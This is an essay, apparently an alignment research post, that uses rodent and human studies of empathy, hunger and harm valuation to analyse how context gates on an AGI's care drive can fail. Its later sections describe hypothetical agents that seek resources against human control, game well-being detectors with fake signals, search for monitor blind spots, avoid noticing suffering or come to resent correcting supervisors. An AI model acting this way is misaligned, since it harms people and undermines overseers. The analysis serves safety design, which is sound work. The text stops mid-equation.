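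Individual rats varied widely around this average. Most of the 24 didn't switch levers even when switching meant no loss of food. They were able to switch, and did so as readily as the others when the researchers later made the lever they had been avoiding deliver three pellets. A few rats pressed neither lever on some trials, and one of them skipped 32 out of 60. A rat's own reaction to delivering a shock predicted whether it would switch, but how much the victim squeaked or froze did not. The rats that switched were slower to collect their food after delivering a shock.

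Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues warn that none of this shows altruism. Rats also switch levers to avoid a loud noise or a bright light. They may switch when a neighbour is shocked because its reaction is unpleasant in the same way, or because it makes them fear for their own safety.

### Mothers choosing between pups and cocaine

The strength of a social motive can also change within one animal over a few days. Researchers have tracked this in mother rats by comparing how strongly pups and cocaine attract them. *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli* (2020) describes one version of the test. From the fourth to the seventh day after giving birth, each mother had a daily session with pups in one chamber and a later session with cocaine in another. The chamber where she then chooses to spend her time indicates which reward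 she prefers.

In 2001, Brandi Mattson and colleagues tested whether mother rats preferred a chamber they associated with pups or one they associated with cocaine, at several points after birth. On about the eighth day, most preferred the pup chamber, but by the sixteenth day most preferred the cocaine chamber. The review *What can challenging reproductive contexts tell us about the rat's maternal behavior?* similarly describes maternal motivation in the first week as seemingly invulnerable. It adds that mothers at that stage learn to prefer a chamber associated with pups but not one associated with food.

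The change roughly follows the pups' needs, as they are helpless at first and begin to manage without their mother in the third week. An alignment drive with a similar schedule would be dangerous because people would still need its protection.

Tests of this kind show which reward an animal prefers, but not how much of one it would trade for the other, and the preference may depend on the dose. An even result can also be misleading. *Differences in social interaction- vs. cocaine reward in mouse vs. rat* reports that nine rats, on average, divided their time about equally between a chamber associated with another rat's company and one associated with a fairly large dose of cocaine, and infers that the two rewards are equally strong. But the average would be the same if half the rats strongly preferred company and the other half cocaine.

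The same review describes how mother rats satisfy two competing motives. Rats become fertile again within a day of giving birth, so for some hours they are motivated both to mate and to look after their pups. In a large enclosure, they do both, at different times and in different places. A laboratory test that forces a choice can therefore make two drives look more opposed than they are in ordinary life.

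### Hunger and the company of others

Hunger can reverse a preference within hours. *Hunger may be more motivating than thirst, anxiety, or fear* (Medical Xpress, 2016) describes an experiment in which mice that had been living alone could spend time near another mouse or near food. Well-fed mice strongly preferred the company, while hungry ones shifted towards the food. Hungry mice would also enter a chamber that smelled of foxes if there was food inside.

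*Hunger-Driven Motivational State Competition* (Burnett, Li and colleagues, 2016) found that hunger suppressed thirst, anxiety, fear and social interest in mice, but often only when they could get at food. In a follow-up study, *Need-based prioritization of behavior* (Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues, 2019), male mice spent 20 minutes with a receptive female after eating freely or going 18 or 48 hours without food. The hungrier mice spent less time mating when there was food in the cage, but hunger made no difference when there was none.

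So hunger made eating more attractive without making mating itself less attractive, and a mouse can't eat and mate at once. In the reward formula, the gate on food had risen while the gate on mating hadn't changed. Someone who watched only the mice with food might wrongly conclude that hunger turns the social drive down. The competition also ran the other way, as the mice ate less when a female was present, however hungry they were, and ate more after she had gone.

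The researchers also made well-fed mice act hungry by using light to activate the neurons that drive feeding. These mice spent even less time mating than mice that had eaten nothing for two days. Those neurons normally stop firing once food is available, but the light kept them active. A need signal that stays on after the need has been met can thus distort behaviour more than the need itself.

Company and mating are rewards for the mouse itself, so these experiments don't measure concern for others. Experiments on how mice treat pups come closer to measuring it.

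### Hunger and hormones together

Female mice that have never had young usually ignore pups or look after them. *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* (Cao, Ammari and colleagues, 2025) found that about 60% of these mice attacked pups after a few hours without food. Restoring their food reduced the attacks. Mice that had cared for pups earlier in the day were as likely to attack as mice that had ignored them.

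Hunger didn't make the mice more aggressive in general, since they were no more likely to attack adult mice or prey. They also didn't seem to mistake pups for food. The neurons that drive feeding become less active when a hungry mouse detects food, but they became more active when it investigated a pup.

The mice that attacked were no hungrier than those that did not, so the researchers looked at their reproductive cycle, which lasts four to five days. The proportion that attacked ranged from 32% in oestrus to 70% in metestrus, the next stage. This proportion followed the ratio of progesterone to oestradiol, not the level of either hormone alone.

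Among well-fed mice, the stage of the estrous cycle made no difference to how they treated pups. If the researchers had studied only well-fed mice, they would have concluded that hormones don't affect this behavior. Anyone who tests an artificial agent by changing one condition at a time could similarly miss a dangerous combination of conditions.

Cao and colleagues traced the interaction to neurons in a brain area that supports parental care. The hormones affect how many of one type of channel these neurons have, and these channels help keep the neurons active. Hunger releases a chemical that inhibits the channels. Neurons with many channels stay active during hunger, but neurons with few go quiet, and the mouse is then likely to attack. Drugs that blocked the channels directly made well-fed mice attack too, though only four mice received them.

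These mice attacked when their caring drive was switched off, although one would ordinarily expect neglect. Perhaps the neurons that support care also inhibit others that promote aggression. If so, lowering the weight on a social drive can release a competing behaviour that the drive had been suppressing.

The change also took time to develop. Artificially activating the hunger signal during an encounter with pups, or for the 15 minutes before it, had no effect, but activating it for the 30 minutes before made every mouse attack. A mouse's behavior therefore depended partly on its state half an hour earlier, which an observer who saw only the encounter would not know.

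In the study's statistical model, the hormone ratio accounts for only about 7% of the variation in whether a hungry mouse attacks. Mice at the same stage of the cycle behaved differently, possibly because their hormone levels or receptors differed.

Feeding and parenting can interfere with each other. According to the review *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, the presence of pups can suppress eating in hungry mice.

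### Seminary students in a hurry

Something as minor as being late can make people less willing to help. For the 1973 paper *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, John Darley and Daniel Batson asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. They told some students they were late, some that they were on time and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those on time and 10% of those who were late.

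Half the students were going to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. These students helped more often than those with another topic (53% against 29%), but the difference was not statistically significant. In 1975, the psychologist Anthony Greenwald argued that the data were too weak to show that thinking about the parable makes no difference, and if anything pointed towards an effect. Even so, people often retell the result as proof that it makes none.

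The result for hurry also depends on a very small late group. Only one of its 10 students helped, and if two more had, the rate would have been 30% instead of 10%. The direction of the effect is plausible, but 10% is not a reliable estimate of how often hurried people help.

The late students may not have put self-interest ahead of concern for others, because someone was waiting for them. Batson and several colleagues examined this in 1978 with another small group of students. Most hurried students stopped to help if they believed the experimenter didn't particularly need them, but few did if they believed their participation was important. At least part of the conflict was between two people who each had some claim on the student's help. An AGI that cared about people would often face conflicts like this, and giving more weight to caring would not resolve them.

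### The price of another person's pain

The most precise measurements come from *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015), in which volunteers chose between a smaller sum of money with fewer electric shocks and a larger sum with more. The volunteer always received the money, but the shocks would go to the volunteer in half the choices and to an anonymous stranger in the other half. The researchers adjusted the shocks to be painful but tolerable for each person. Each volunteer made 172 choices, and at the end a computer picked one to carry out.

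The researchers fitted a formula to each person's choices. Leaving out a correction for loss aversion, the value of accepting a worse option for more money is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the person minds the shocks. Each person has one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's. Someone is indifferent when ΔV is zero, which happens when the money per shock is

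Δm/Δs = κ/(1 − κ)

So κ sets a price per shock. With money measured in pounds, that price is about 44p when κ is 0.31 and about 73p when κ is 0.42. The fitted formula correctly predicted about 84% of choices.

Most people demanded more money to shock the stranger than to shock themselves, although some did the opposite. Before making their choices, 43 of the 89 volunteers in the first study took a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin. The others took a placebo. These were the average prices per shock:

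| | Own pain | Stranger's pain |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 35p | 44p |
| Citalopram | 60p | 73p |

Suppose someone can earn £6 by giving a stranger ten more shocks. A person who values sparing the stranger each shock at 44p will accept, because £6 is more than £4.40. If that value rises to 73p, the total becomes £7.30 and the same person will refuse. The offer and the facts the person knows are unchanged, but the exchange rate between shocks and money is different. Citalopram did not change how much current people needed before they felt pain, and changes in mood did not explain the result.

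The second study gave 43 of its 86 volunteers levodopa, which raises dopamine levels. Neither the price people put on their own pain nor the price they put on a stranger's changed significantly, but the gap between the two shrank until people no longer clearly minded a stranger's pain more than their own. Over the whole experiment, people on levodopa chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than people on the placebo did. This evidence is weaker because the result only just reached significance (p = 0.040), and a direct test of whether the two drugs affected the gap differently was not significant (p = 0.152).

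### How a brain-wide chemical can change an exchange rate

Serotonin and dopamine are neuromodulators. Relatively small groups of neurons release them across large parts of the brain, where they change how strongly other neurons respond. Other circuits supply details such as who is about to be hurt or how much money is on offer, which a signal this widespread can't convey. The neuromodulator only has to change how much those details affect the decision.

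The citalopram results fit this idea well. Multiplying both placebo prices by 1.7 gives 60p and 75p, very close to the prices that people on the drug set. A single multiplier on harm, regardless of who suffers it, could therefore explain both changes. Dividing the value of money by 1.7 would explain them equally well, since only the ratio between the two can be inferred from people's choices. Crockett and colleagues likewise suggest that serotonin affects how people weigh bad outcomes against good ones in general, rather than how they think about other people. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes earlier findings consistent with this, in which rats with depleted serotonin became insensitive to punishment.

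A multiplier on aversion to every kind of harm is an imprecise way to make someone kinder. The volunteers on citalopram became more protective of strangers and, to about the same degree, of themselves. If an AGI had a similar control, turning it up might make it more careful with people and also more determined to avoid damage to itself.

Levodopa seems to have changed the balance between self and other, which scaling all harm by the same factor can't do. One explanation is that some circuits are more sensitive to dopamine than others. Crockett and colleagues suggest another, based on beliefs rather than weights. People can't be sure how much a shock hurts a stranger, so they may demand extra money as a precaution. If dopamine makes them feel more certain, they will stop demanding the extra money, even though they care about the stranger as much as before. The data fit both explanations,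 and a designer who sees an agent become less considerate would likewise be unsure whether its drives or its beliefs had changed.

The volunteers were healthy adults aged 18 to 35 who took one dose, so the figures don't show what citalopram does to patients who take it for months. Because an oral drug reaches the whole brain, the study also can't show where citalopram had its effect.

### How much of the behaviour is learned

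An animal's choices reflect what its value function has learned as well as its innate drives, so designers can't read these exchange rates as the weights of those drives.

The lever experiment shows how large the learned part can be. Before the test, the researchers gave the rats in the main group four shocks of their own. When they skipped this step with another 14 rats, only 2 switched levers, and the group as a whole showed no significant change. This roughly fits Byrnes's proposed circuit, in which predictors learn to recognize pain in others from the animal's own pain. But the experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that the shocks simply made the rats more fearful, which would also explain the result.

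Practice can also make behaviour less sensitive to harm. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues examined 21 rats that had done about 480 more trials than the others and firmly preferred one lever. As a group, these rats did not switch when their preferred lever began to shock a neighbour. Their social drive was presumably no weaker than other rats', but they had formed a habit before the lever harmed anyone. An AGI that learned its work in a simulation without people might have the same problem once it worked among them.

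Cao and colleagues tested only female mice that had never met pups. They cite another recent study in which repeated contact with pups seemed to prevent hunger from making females aggressive toward them. Nobody yet knows how this works. A designer who copied only the innate circuit from an inexperienced mouse would also copy its vulnerability to hunger, which ordinary experience seems to remove.

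People's prices depend on even more learning. The volunteers in the money experiment had grown up with rules about hurting others, and most probably thought of themselves as decent. Their choices were anonymous, so they couldn't win a real audience's approval, but they could still imagine approval, which Byrnes thinks produces pride. The 44p could come from sympathy, pride or a rule learned in childhood, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

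Suppose, purely for illustration, that innate sympathy accounts for 15p of that price and learning for the other 29p. If a designer set the innate drive to produce 44p by itself and then gave the agent a human-like upbringing, the agent would charge 73p. If the designer instead set the drive to 15p and left out the upbringing, the agent would care about a third as much as people do.

The measured rates also apply only within the range tested. A rat that would give up one pellet but not two was tested with only a few sweets, and the volunteers were choosing about mild shocks. None of these experiments tested what happens when the reward is thousands of times larger, or when the one choosing has far more power than anyone it might harm.

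## Context gates in an artificial agent and how they fail

Hunger changes how a mouse treats pups, and one dose of citalopram changes how much money a person wants in exchange for causing a stranger pain. An artificial agent would have context gates like these only if its designers built them or let it learn them. Designers have good reasons to want some, since an agent should care more about charging when its battery is nearly flat, and it shouldn't keep stopping to explore in the middle of a delicate job. But a mechanism that can turn a drive up can usually turn it down too, and people need the alignment drive to keep working when the agent is busy or short of power.

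### LeCun's configurator

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, a deep-learning researcher who was then at Meta, sketches an agent whose drives have adjustable weights. He works with costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. The cost of a state *s* is

C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

Each ICᵢ is an intrinsic cost, LeCun's name for a hard-wired drive. His examples include pain, hunger, curiosity, enjoyment of other people's company and praise, and discomfort at their pain. Each TCⱼ is a learned estimate of future intrinsic costs, so these terms act as the value function. A separate module, the configurator, sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ to suit the task, which lets the agent focus on different goals at different times. In the reward formula used so far, uᵢ corresponds to a drive's weight multiplied by its context gate.

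To plan, the agent proposes a series of actions, predicts the states that would follow, adds up their costs and revises the actions until the total is low. It then takes the first action and plans again.

LeCun says the intrinsic costs must be immutable so that the agent's behaviour can't drift, but the configurator can change their weights from one task to the next. Suppose the agent can meet a deadline only by hurting someone. Hurting the person has an intrinsic cost of 5, and missing the deadline has a cost of 4. With both weights at 1, the agent misses the deadline. If the configurator halves the weight on human pain to help the agent concentrate, the weighted cost of hurting the person falls to 2.5 and the agent hurts them, even though the hard-wired term still returns 5 as designed.

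A configurator that learns could make this worse. If designers trained it to lower the agent's total weighted cost, it could take weight off whatever was going badly. Say the weights must add up to 1, and the current costs are 8 for human pain and 1 for a low battery. An even split gives a total of 4.5, while putting all the weight on the battery gives a total of 1. The more pain people were in, the more the configurator could lower the total by shifting weight away from that pain. Designers would therefore have to train it on something it couldn't reweight, such as the unweighted sum of the costs.

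LeCun's agent also has a faster mode, in which it goes straight from perception to action without predicting outcomes or evaluating their costs. It learns these reactions by imitating its earlier plans. If the weight on human pain was low when it made those plans, the reactions could preserve that trade-off even after the configurator raised the weight again.

### Byrnes's criticism of the design

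Byrnes objects more to the intrinsic costs themselves than to the configurator. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he argues that hunger, pain and curiosity all work against human control. An agent that dislikes a low battery and suspects that people might not recharge it has a reason to sweet-talk them. It would do even better to make sure it could recharge without asking.

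Byrnes argues that treating the agent well would not be enough, even though people have the same drives and can still be lovely colleagues. Sociopaths feel hunger, pain and curiosity too, and being kind to them doesn't make them kind in return. The agent would also need social drives, and he sees no strong reason to expect those to outweigh the others whenever they conflict.

LeCun describes the social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses at an implementation. In his version, workers rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a nearby human is feeling joy or is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the designers freeze it and add its score to the other costs. The network would have to score scenes unlike any the workers rated, and the learned critic would have to evaluate plans unlike any the agent had tried, so an error in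 either could make a terrible plan look excellent.

LeCun's paper is openly a vision paper and treats every other component just as briefly, but Byrnes anticipates this defence and rejects it. He says that if someone proposed to bioengineer a new intelligent species and gave a few sentence fragments on how to make it care about people, the sensible response would be to halt the rest of the programme until that part was settled. His argument shows that the design lacks a working alignment drive, but not that it couldn't have one.

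### Rewards that depend on need

Homeostatic reinforcement learning makes the weights depend on circumstances without a separate module to set them. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and so on close to a set point. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combine all of an animal's deficits into a single number, which they call the drive:

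D = (Σᵢ dᵢⁿ)^(1/m)

Here dᵢ is the distance of need *i* from its set point, and *n* and *m* are constants. (D is one total for the whole animal, unlike the separate innate drives discussed so far.) The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces D:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Keramati and Gutkin proposed this as a theory of animals. They choose *n* > *m* > 1 because the formula then reproduces several facts about behaviour. For example, food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and a strong need makes it less rewarding to satisfy a different one. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies the approach to agents that use deep learning.

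A designer could add "care" to the list of needs. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, suppose the agent helps someone enough to reduce its care deficit from 2 to 1. If it has no other deficit, D falls from √16 = 4 to √1 = 1 and the reward is 3. If it also has an energy deficit of 3, D falls only from √(81 + 16) to √(81 + 1), and the reward is about 0.79.

| Energy deficit | D before helping | D after helping | Reward for helping |
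|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 9.85 | 9.06 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 36.22 | 36.01 | 0.21 |

The person's need for help and the quality of the agent's help are the same in every row. But a low battery weakens the alignment drive, so a separate curiosity reward of 1, which was too small to outweigh helping when the battery was full, now outweighs it. This can happen even when the agent has no way to recharge.

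This muting comes from the root. With *m* = 1, the deficit terms add up, and the same help gives a reward of 2⁴ − 1⁴ = 15 at any battery level. Reducing the energy deficit from 3 to 2 gives 65, so the agent would still recharge first if it could. If it couldn't recharge, the low battery would no longer make other distractions more tempting than helping.

Animals may not always use the root either. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. But in Burnett and colleagues' experiment, hungry mice mated less only when there was food in the cage, which looks more like competition between two rewards than like one need suppressing another.

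### When care is satisfied

Under the formula, the care drive can also be satiated. If the agent has no other deficits, reducing the care deficit from 3 to 2 gives a reward of 5, from 2 to 1 gives 3, and from 1 to 0 gives 1. Going one unit past the set point gives a reward of −1, just as drinking past satiety is punishing in Keramati and Gutkin's model.

Whether this is dangerous depends on what the deficit measures. If it measures how far people are from being well, the agent stops when they no longer need help. If it measures an appetite for helping that grows over time, the agent can satisfy it in the morning and ignore an accident in the afternoon. Hunger works more like the second version, so a designer who copied an animal's circuit might build that one by default.

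Satiety also has an advantage. An agent that wants people to reach a set point has no reason to put them on heroin drips, because overshooting reduces its reward. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent that began 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge never strayed more than 40 units from it in a million trials. But that agent moved one unit at a time and could always step back, while an AGI might take a single large, irreversible step.

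Paying for reductions in D also has an effect on timing. Added up over the future with a discount factor γ, the rewards come to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

An agent that maximizes this total also minimizes its discounted future deficits, which is the central result of Keramati and Gutkin's paper. The result fails when γ is 1, because the second term vanishes. The agent can then let a deficit grow to any size, provided it corrects the deficit later.

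A γ slightly below 1 leaves a milder version of this problem if the agent has other rewards. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent harms people, raising its care deficit from 0 to 3, then fully repairs the harm ten steps later. It loses 9 at once and regains 9 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 8.14, for a net loss of 0.86. A task bonus of 1 would make the harm worthwhile. If the designers instead subtracted the full value of D at every step, the agent would lose about 86 over the same ten steps. Rewarding improvement therefore penalizes a farsighted agent only slightly for temporary harm, unless designers give care a much larger weight.

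The reward also has to rely on an estimate of how much an event helps. Keramati and Gutkin argue that animals estimate the benefit of food and water from taste and smell, which would explain why they like saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. In an experiment they discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water when the water arrived in the mouth, but not when a tube carried the same amount straight to the stomach.

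A care drive could have both faults. The agent might learn to produce the appearance of well-being, the equivalent of saccharin, and it would have no incentive to help in ways its detectors couldn't register. An animal full of saccharin is still hungry because its body measures the real deficit. People's well-being is outside the agent's body, so the appearance of help could satisfy the care drive completely.

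### Who counts as a person

Even an alignment drive that no other need can mute has a gate of its own, because something has to determine whom it applies to. In Byrnes's proposed circuit, this is the flag for "thinking of another person". His formula for sympathy, simplified earlier to r = f × a × p, needs another factor to show it:

r = g × f × a × p

The factor *g* is 1 when the flag is on and 0 when it is off. The other factors are the friend-or-enemy setting (*f*), arousal (*a*) and how the other person seems to feel (*p*). *Social drives 1* lists five ways sympathy can fail to respond to someone who is suffering, and each corresponds to one of these factors.

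| What goes wrong | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|
| The agent isn't thinking about the person | g = 0 |
| It thinks about them but not as a person, for example as an automaton | g = 0 |
| It sees them as an enemy | f is negative |
| It sees them as unimportant | a is close to 0 |
| It wrongly believes they are doing well | p has the wrong value |

These are false negatives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes compares this to how people regard bacteria, whose welfare hardly anyone considers. An AGI with this kind of error could be equally indifferent to people.

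A false positive is concern for something that doesn't warrant it. Byrnes's silly example is concern for the welfare of teddy bears, and his serious one is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA. An AGI that cared about teddy bears would use resources on them that could have helped people.

A more sensitive detector misses fewer people but mistakes more objects for people. If it gives a patient with a bandaged face a score of 0.4 and a lifelike doll a score of 0.6, no threshold will include the patient and exclude the doll. Missing a person seems much worse than fussing over a doll, so there is reason to set the threshold low. But a capable agent could also make dolls. If pleasing a real person took as much effort as making 1,000 dolls that seemed delighted, an agent that counted the dolls as people would make dolls.

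Byrnes describes a version of this in his reply to LeCun. An agent finds that films of happy people raise its score for human joy, so it starts making its own films. While adjusting the settings, it discovers that certain textures produce an extremely high score, and it plays the result on a loop, which becomes harmful once someone wants to switch the film off.

The boundary of what triggers people's innate detectors also moves. Byrnes thinks they reliably respond to family members and reliably don't respond to bacteria. Between those extremes, someone who regards bees as automatons may begin to care about them after reading an essay or seeing friends begin to care, and people can also stop caring. Byrnes prefers to tune an AGI's detectors to people alone, which would make animals' treatment depend on what people want for them. He expects this to protect animals by and large, since most people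 want them treated well when it requires no sacrifice, but the protection is weak when it does.

### Fixing the setting at "friend"

Byrnes's proposal to keep *f* always positive would remove the third row of the table. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* shows why this matters for an AGI. It suggests that someone drifts towards "friend" if we associate them with good things, such as food when we are hungry, and may drift towards "enemy" if we associate them with bad things. A supervisor who kept interrupting an AGI's experiments would be associated with frustration. If *f* could become negative, the AGI would eventually find the supervisor's distress rewarding, and the people who corrected it most often would be most at risk.

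Designers would have to fix the size of *f* as well as its sign, because a positive *f* could still shrink to 0.01. They would also have to address *a*, which depends on how much seems to be at stake. As an AGI became more powerful, fewer people could affect its plans, and *a* might shrink for nearly everyone. A constant *a* would prevent this, but the agent would then care no more about a person in a high-stakes encounter than in a trivial one.

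### Learning not to notice

The failures in the first two rows of the table are harder to deal with because the agent has a motive to cause them. Sympathy rewards the agent for looking away from suffering as well as for relieving it.

If noticing someone in pain is worth −3 to an agent and the effort of helping is worth −2, noticing and helping totals −5, while keeping its attention elsewhere is worth 0. Doubling the weight on sympathy lowers the total for noticing and helping to −8 and leaves avoidance at 0, so a stronger alignment drive gives the agent a stronger reason to look away. The extra weight helps only after the agent has noticed and can't stop thinking about what it saw.

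According to *Social drives 1*, looking away is only the simplest method. People can also talk themselves into seeing the sufferer as an enemy, less than a person, unimportant, or doing fine. Fixing *f* would block only one of these methods.

One of LeCun's suggested drives is to feel good on perceiving joy in *nearby* humans, which would make proximity another context gate. If the agent likewise felt discomfort only at the distress of nearby humans, it could end that discomfort by leaving the room.

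In people, Approval Reward partly offsets this incentive to look away. Byrnes uses it to explain why people feel better after relieving someone's suffering than they did before noticing it, which sympathy alone can't explain. If real or imagined approval added 6 in the example, noticing and helping would be worth +1, more than looking away, so the gate on sympathy would stay open.

### How readily people avoid empathy

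Psychologists have measured this kind of avoidance. In *Empathy Is Hard Work*, Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019) had people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards. In the first study, both decks led to a photograph of a child refugee. One deck came with an instruction to feel what the child was feeling and write a sentence about it, and the other with one to write a sentence about the child's age and gender. A timer made both tasks take at least ten seconds, and nobody expected to have to give money or help.

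Across 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people choosing between two decks tended to avoid the one that asked for empathy. This held even when both decks asked for three words about an adult's emotions and only one asked people to share the feelings. Participants rated empathy as more effortful and aversive, and felt less successful at it. The avoidance disappeared when researchers made people feel more effective at empathizing.

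This supports Byrnes's claim that people avoid empathy, but not quite his reason, which is that another person's pain hurts. To measure aversion, participants rated how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed the deck had made them feel, and any frustrating task could produce those feelings. The results suggest that people avoid empathy at least partly because it is hard work.

Later studies also found that people's avoidance of empathy depends on the alternative. In *To empathize with a group or an individual?*, Moche, Noryd and colleagues (2025) tested 296 people, who chose empathy 34% of the time when the pictures showed one person and 53% of the time when they showed a group. Sharing feelings took about the same effort in both cases (3.56 and 3.46 on a five-point scale). But the alternative, describing, was harder for a group than for one person (3.30 against 2.74), so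 avoiding empathy saved less effort with groups.

Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) found less avoidance in *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*. Their 24 healthy participants chose to share a child's feelings 52% of the time. But they avoided a different task, choosing to imagine another person's reaction rather than report their own only 40% of the time. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026), people who found empathy more effortful or unpleasant were no less likely to choose it, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate link.

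The human tendency is real but not universal, and effort seems to matter at least as much as distress. Effort is the easier one to fix in an AGI. Designers could run the detectors for people's feelings all the time, so noticing those feelings would take no extra effort.

A more calculating motive for avoiding empathy would remain. The review *Empathy at the Gates* (2022) cites research in which people avoided empathy when helping would demand too much of them. They seem to expect that feeling for someone would lead them to help anyway. An AGI that planned well could make the same prediction and arrange not to find out who its project was hurting.

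### What search does to a gate

A person might stumble on a way around their own sympathy, but a planner looks through many options and picks the one that scores best. Suppose a detector recognizes 95% of harmful plans and its misses are independent. If the planner considers 100 harmful plans, the chance that the detector misses at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

A single harmful plan that the detector misses may be enough for the agent to choose harm. Suppose each harmful plan is worth 10 to the agent's other drives, with a penalty of 20 if the detector recognizes the harm, and the best harmless plan is worth 8. The harmful plans that the detector recognizes score −10, but any that it misses scores 10, so the agent chooses it over the harmless plan.

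More capable agents consider more plans, which offsets some of the benefit of better detectors. A detector that misses 0.1% of harmful plans has about a 10% chance of missing at least one in 100, and more than a 99.99% chance of missing at least one in 10,000. Keeping the chance below 1% over 10,000 harmful plans would require a miss rate of about one in a million.

Real misses wouldn't be independent. If all 100 plans were variations on one idea, the detector might miss all of them or none, and the chance of a miss would stay close to 5%. The calculation is pessimistic in assuming independence, but optimistic in assuming that the planner draws plans at random. LeCun's planner can use gradients, which show how to change each action to lower the predicted cost. If the detector has a blind spot that lowers the cost, the planner can follow the gradients towards it. Byrnes makes the same point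 about an agent that can invent new technology. When it brainstorms, the agent actively seeks out plans that the critic misjudges, and such a plan looks to it like a brilliant idea.

Adding a second detector would reduce the risk substantially if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Two detectors that each miss 5% would together miss 0.25%, and the chance of at least one miss over 100 plans would fall from 99.4% to about 22%. But two networks trained on the same labelled videos would probably miss many of the same plans. Designers could also have the agent consider fewer plans, but this would make it somewhat less competent.

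### Whether to gate the alignment drive at all

The simplest response to these failures is to leave the alignment drive on permanently, at a weight that neither a configurator nor a low battery can change. The usual argument for gating is that concern for others sometimes interferes with what an agent needs to do. A surgeon who felt every patient's pain at full strength might be unable to operate. *Social drives 1* also warns that strong sympathy for one person can lead to harming another, or to making the same person feel better now and worse later.

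These arguments are weaker for an agent that plans. If an operation causes 2 units of pain today and prevents 10 units over the following year, an agent that counts both will operate without switching off its sympathy. It will also weigh one person's pain against another's if it is thinking about both. A gate that dulls sympathy is most useful to an agent that reacts only to its immediate situation.

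Keeping the alignment drive always on at a fixed weight prevents only the failures that come from turning it down. Other drives can still outweigh it. In the earlier example of the skipped check, this happened when the value of the task doubled, even though every gate was fully open.

Designers who want some flexibility can give the gate a minimum. In that example, the alignment drive has a weight of 3 and the task has a weight of 2. At the task's original value, the agent keeps doing the check as long as the gate stays above 2/3, so a minimum of 0.7 would be just enough. Designers could also let circumstances raise the weight on care but never lower it, or leave care out of the root in the homeostatic formula so that other needs can't weaken it.

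Every drive that responds to people's feelings needs the detector. Scoring every plan on whether "the humans will remain in control" avoids some of the problems, because the agent applies that test even when it isn't paying attention to anyone in particular. But the test relies on learned concepts of "humans" and "control", and a planner can search for gaps in those too.

Designers can still choose what happens when the detector is unsure. They could have the drive treat a doubtful case as a person until someone checks, which would waste some effort on dolls and statues. An agent that met many doubtful cases would need a lot of checking and would have a reason to avoid places where it might meet them.

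## How reward strengths become learned motives

An agent may develop only a weak motive to care about people even if its alignment drive has a large weight, never switches off and detects every person the agent meets. The agent plans using its value function, which contains only what it has learned from the drive's signals so far. The strength of the learned motive depends on how often those signals arrive and on which thoughts the learning rule credits for them.

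### How often the signal fires

Suppose the alignment drive gives a reward of 10 for helping someone in trouble, and a chance to help comes up once in 1,000 steps. The drive then averages 0.01 per step. A curiosity drive that gives a steady 0.1 per step contributes ten times as much, although each of its signals is only a hundredth of the size. An agent choosing between a place full of novelty with no people and a dull place with people would get a total reward of 100 over 1,000 steps in the first and 10 in the second, so it would choose the place without people.

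The average doesn't decide what the agent does once it has met someone in trouble. If helping takes 50 steps away from exploring, it costs 5 in lost curiosity reward and brings 10, so an agent that has learned both values accurately will help. But a rare signal gives it few chances to learn. Let each experience close 1% of the gap between the agent's estimate and the actual reward, starting from zero. After 10,000 steps, the agent has helped at most ten people, and it values helping at

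10 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 0.96

The agent has learned from curiosity rewards up to 10,000 times, so it values exploring at almost exactly 0.1 per step. It now values fifty steps of exploring more than helping, so it walks past.

The designers could compensate with a bigger reward, but it would have to be about 52 to bring the estimate up to 5 after ten lessons. With more experience, the agent's estimate would eventually rise to 52, making the drive five times too strong. Extra practice is safer because it keeps the original reward, and about 69 chances to help would bring the estimate to 5. It would also help if the drive responded to thoughts, as Byrnes believes sympathy does, because the agent would then get some signal whenever it thought about someone in trouble.

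Researchers can measure how rarity slows learning in language models, though these are a different kind of system. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model that has already learned from human writing, and the model usually has no separate value function for scoring plans. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics. If a share *p* of the model's answers show some behaviour, the log-odds of the behaviour are L = ln(p/(1 − p)), and each batch of training changes them by roughly

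ΔL = κη × g

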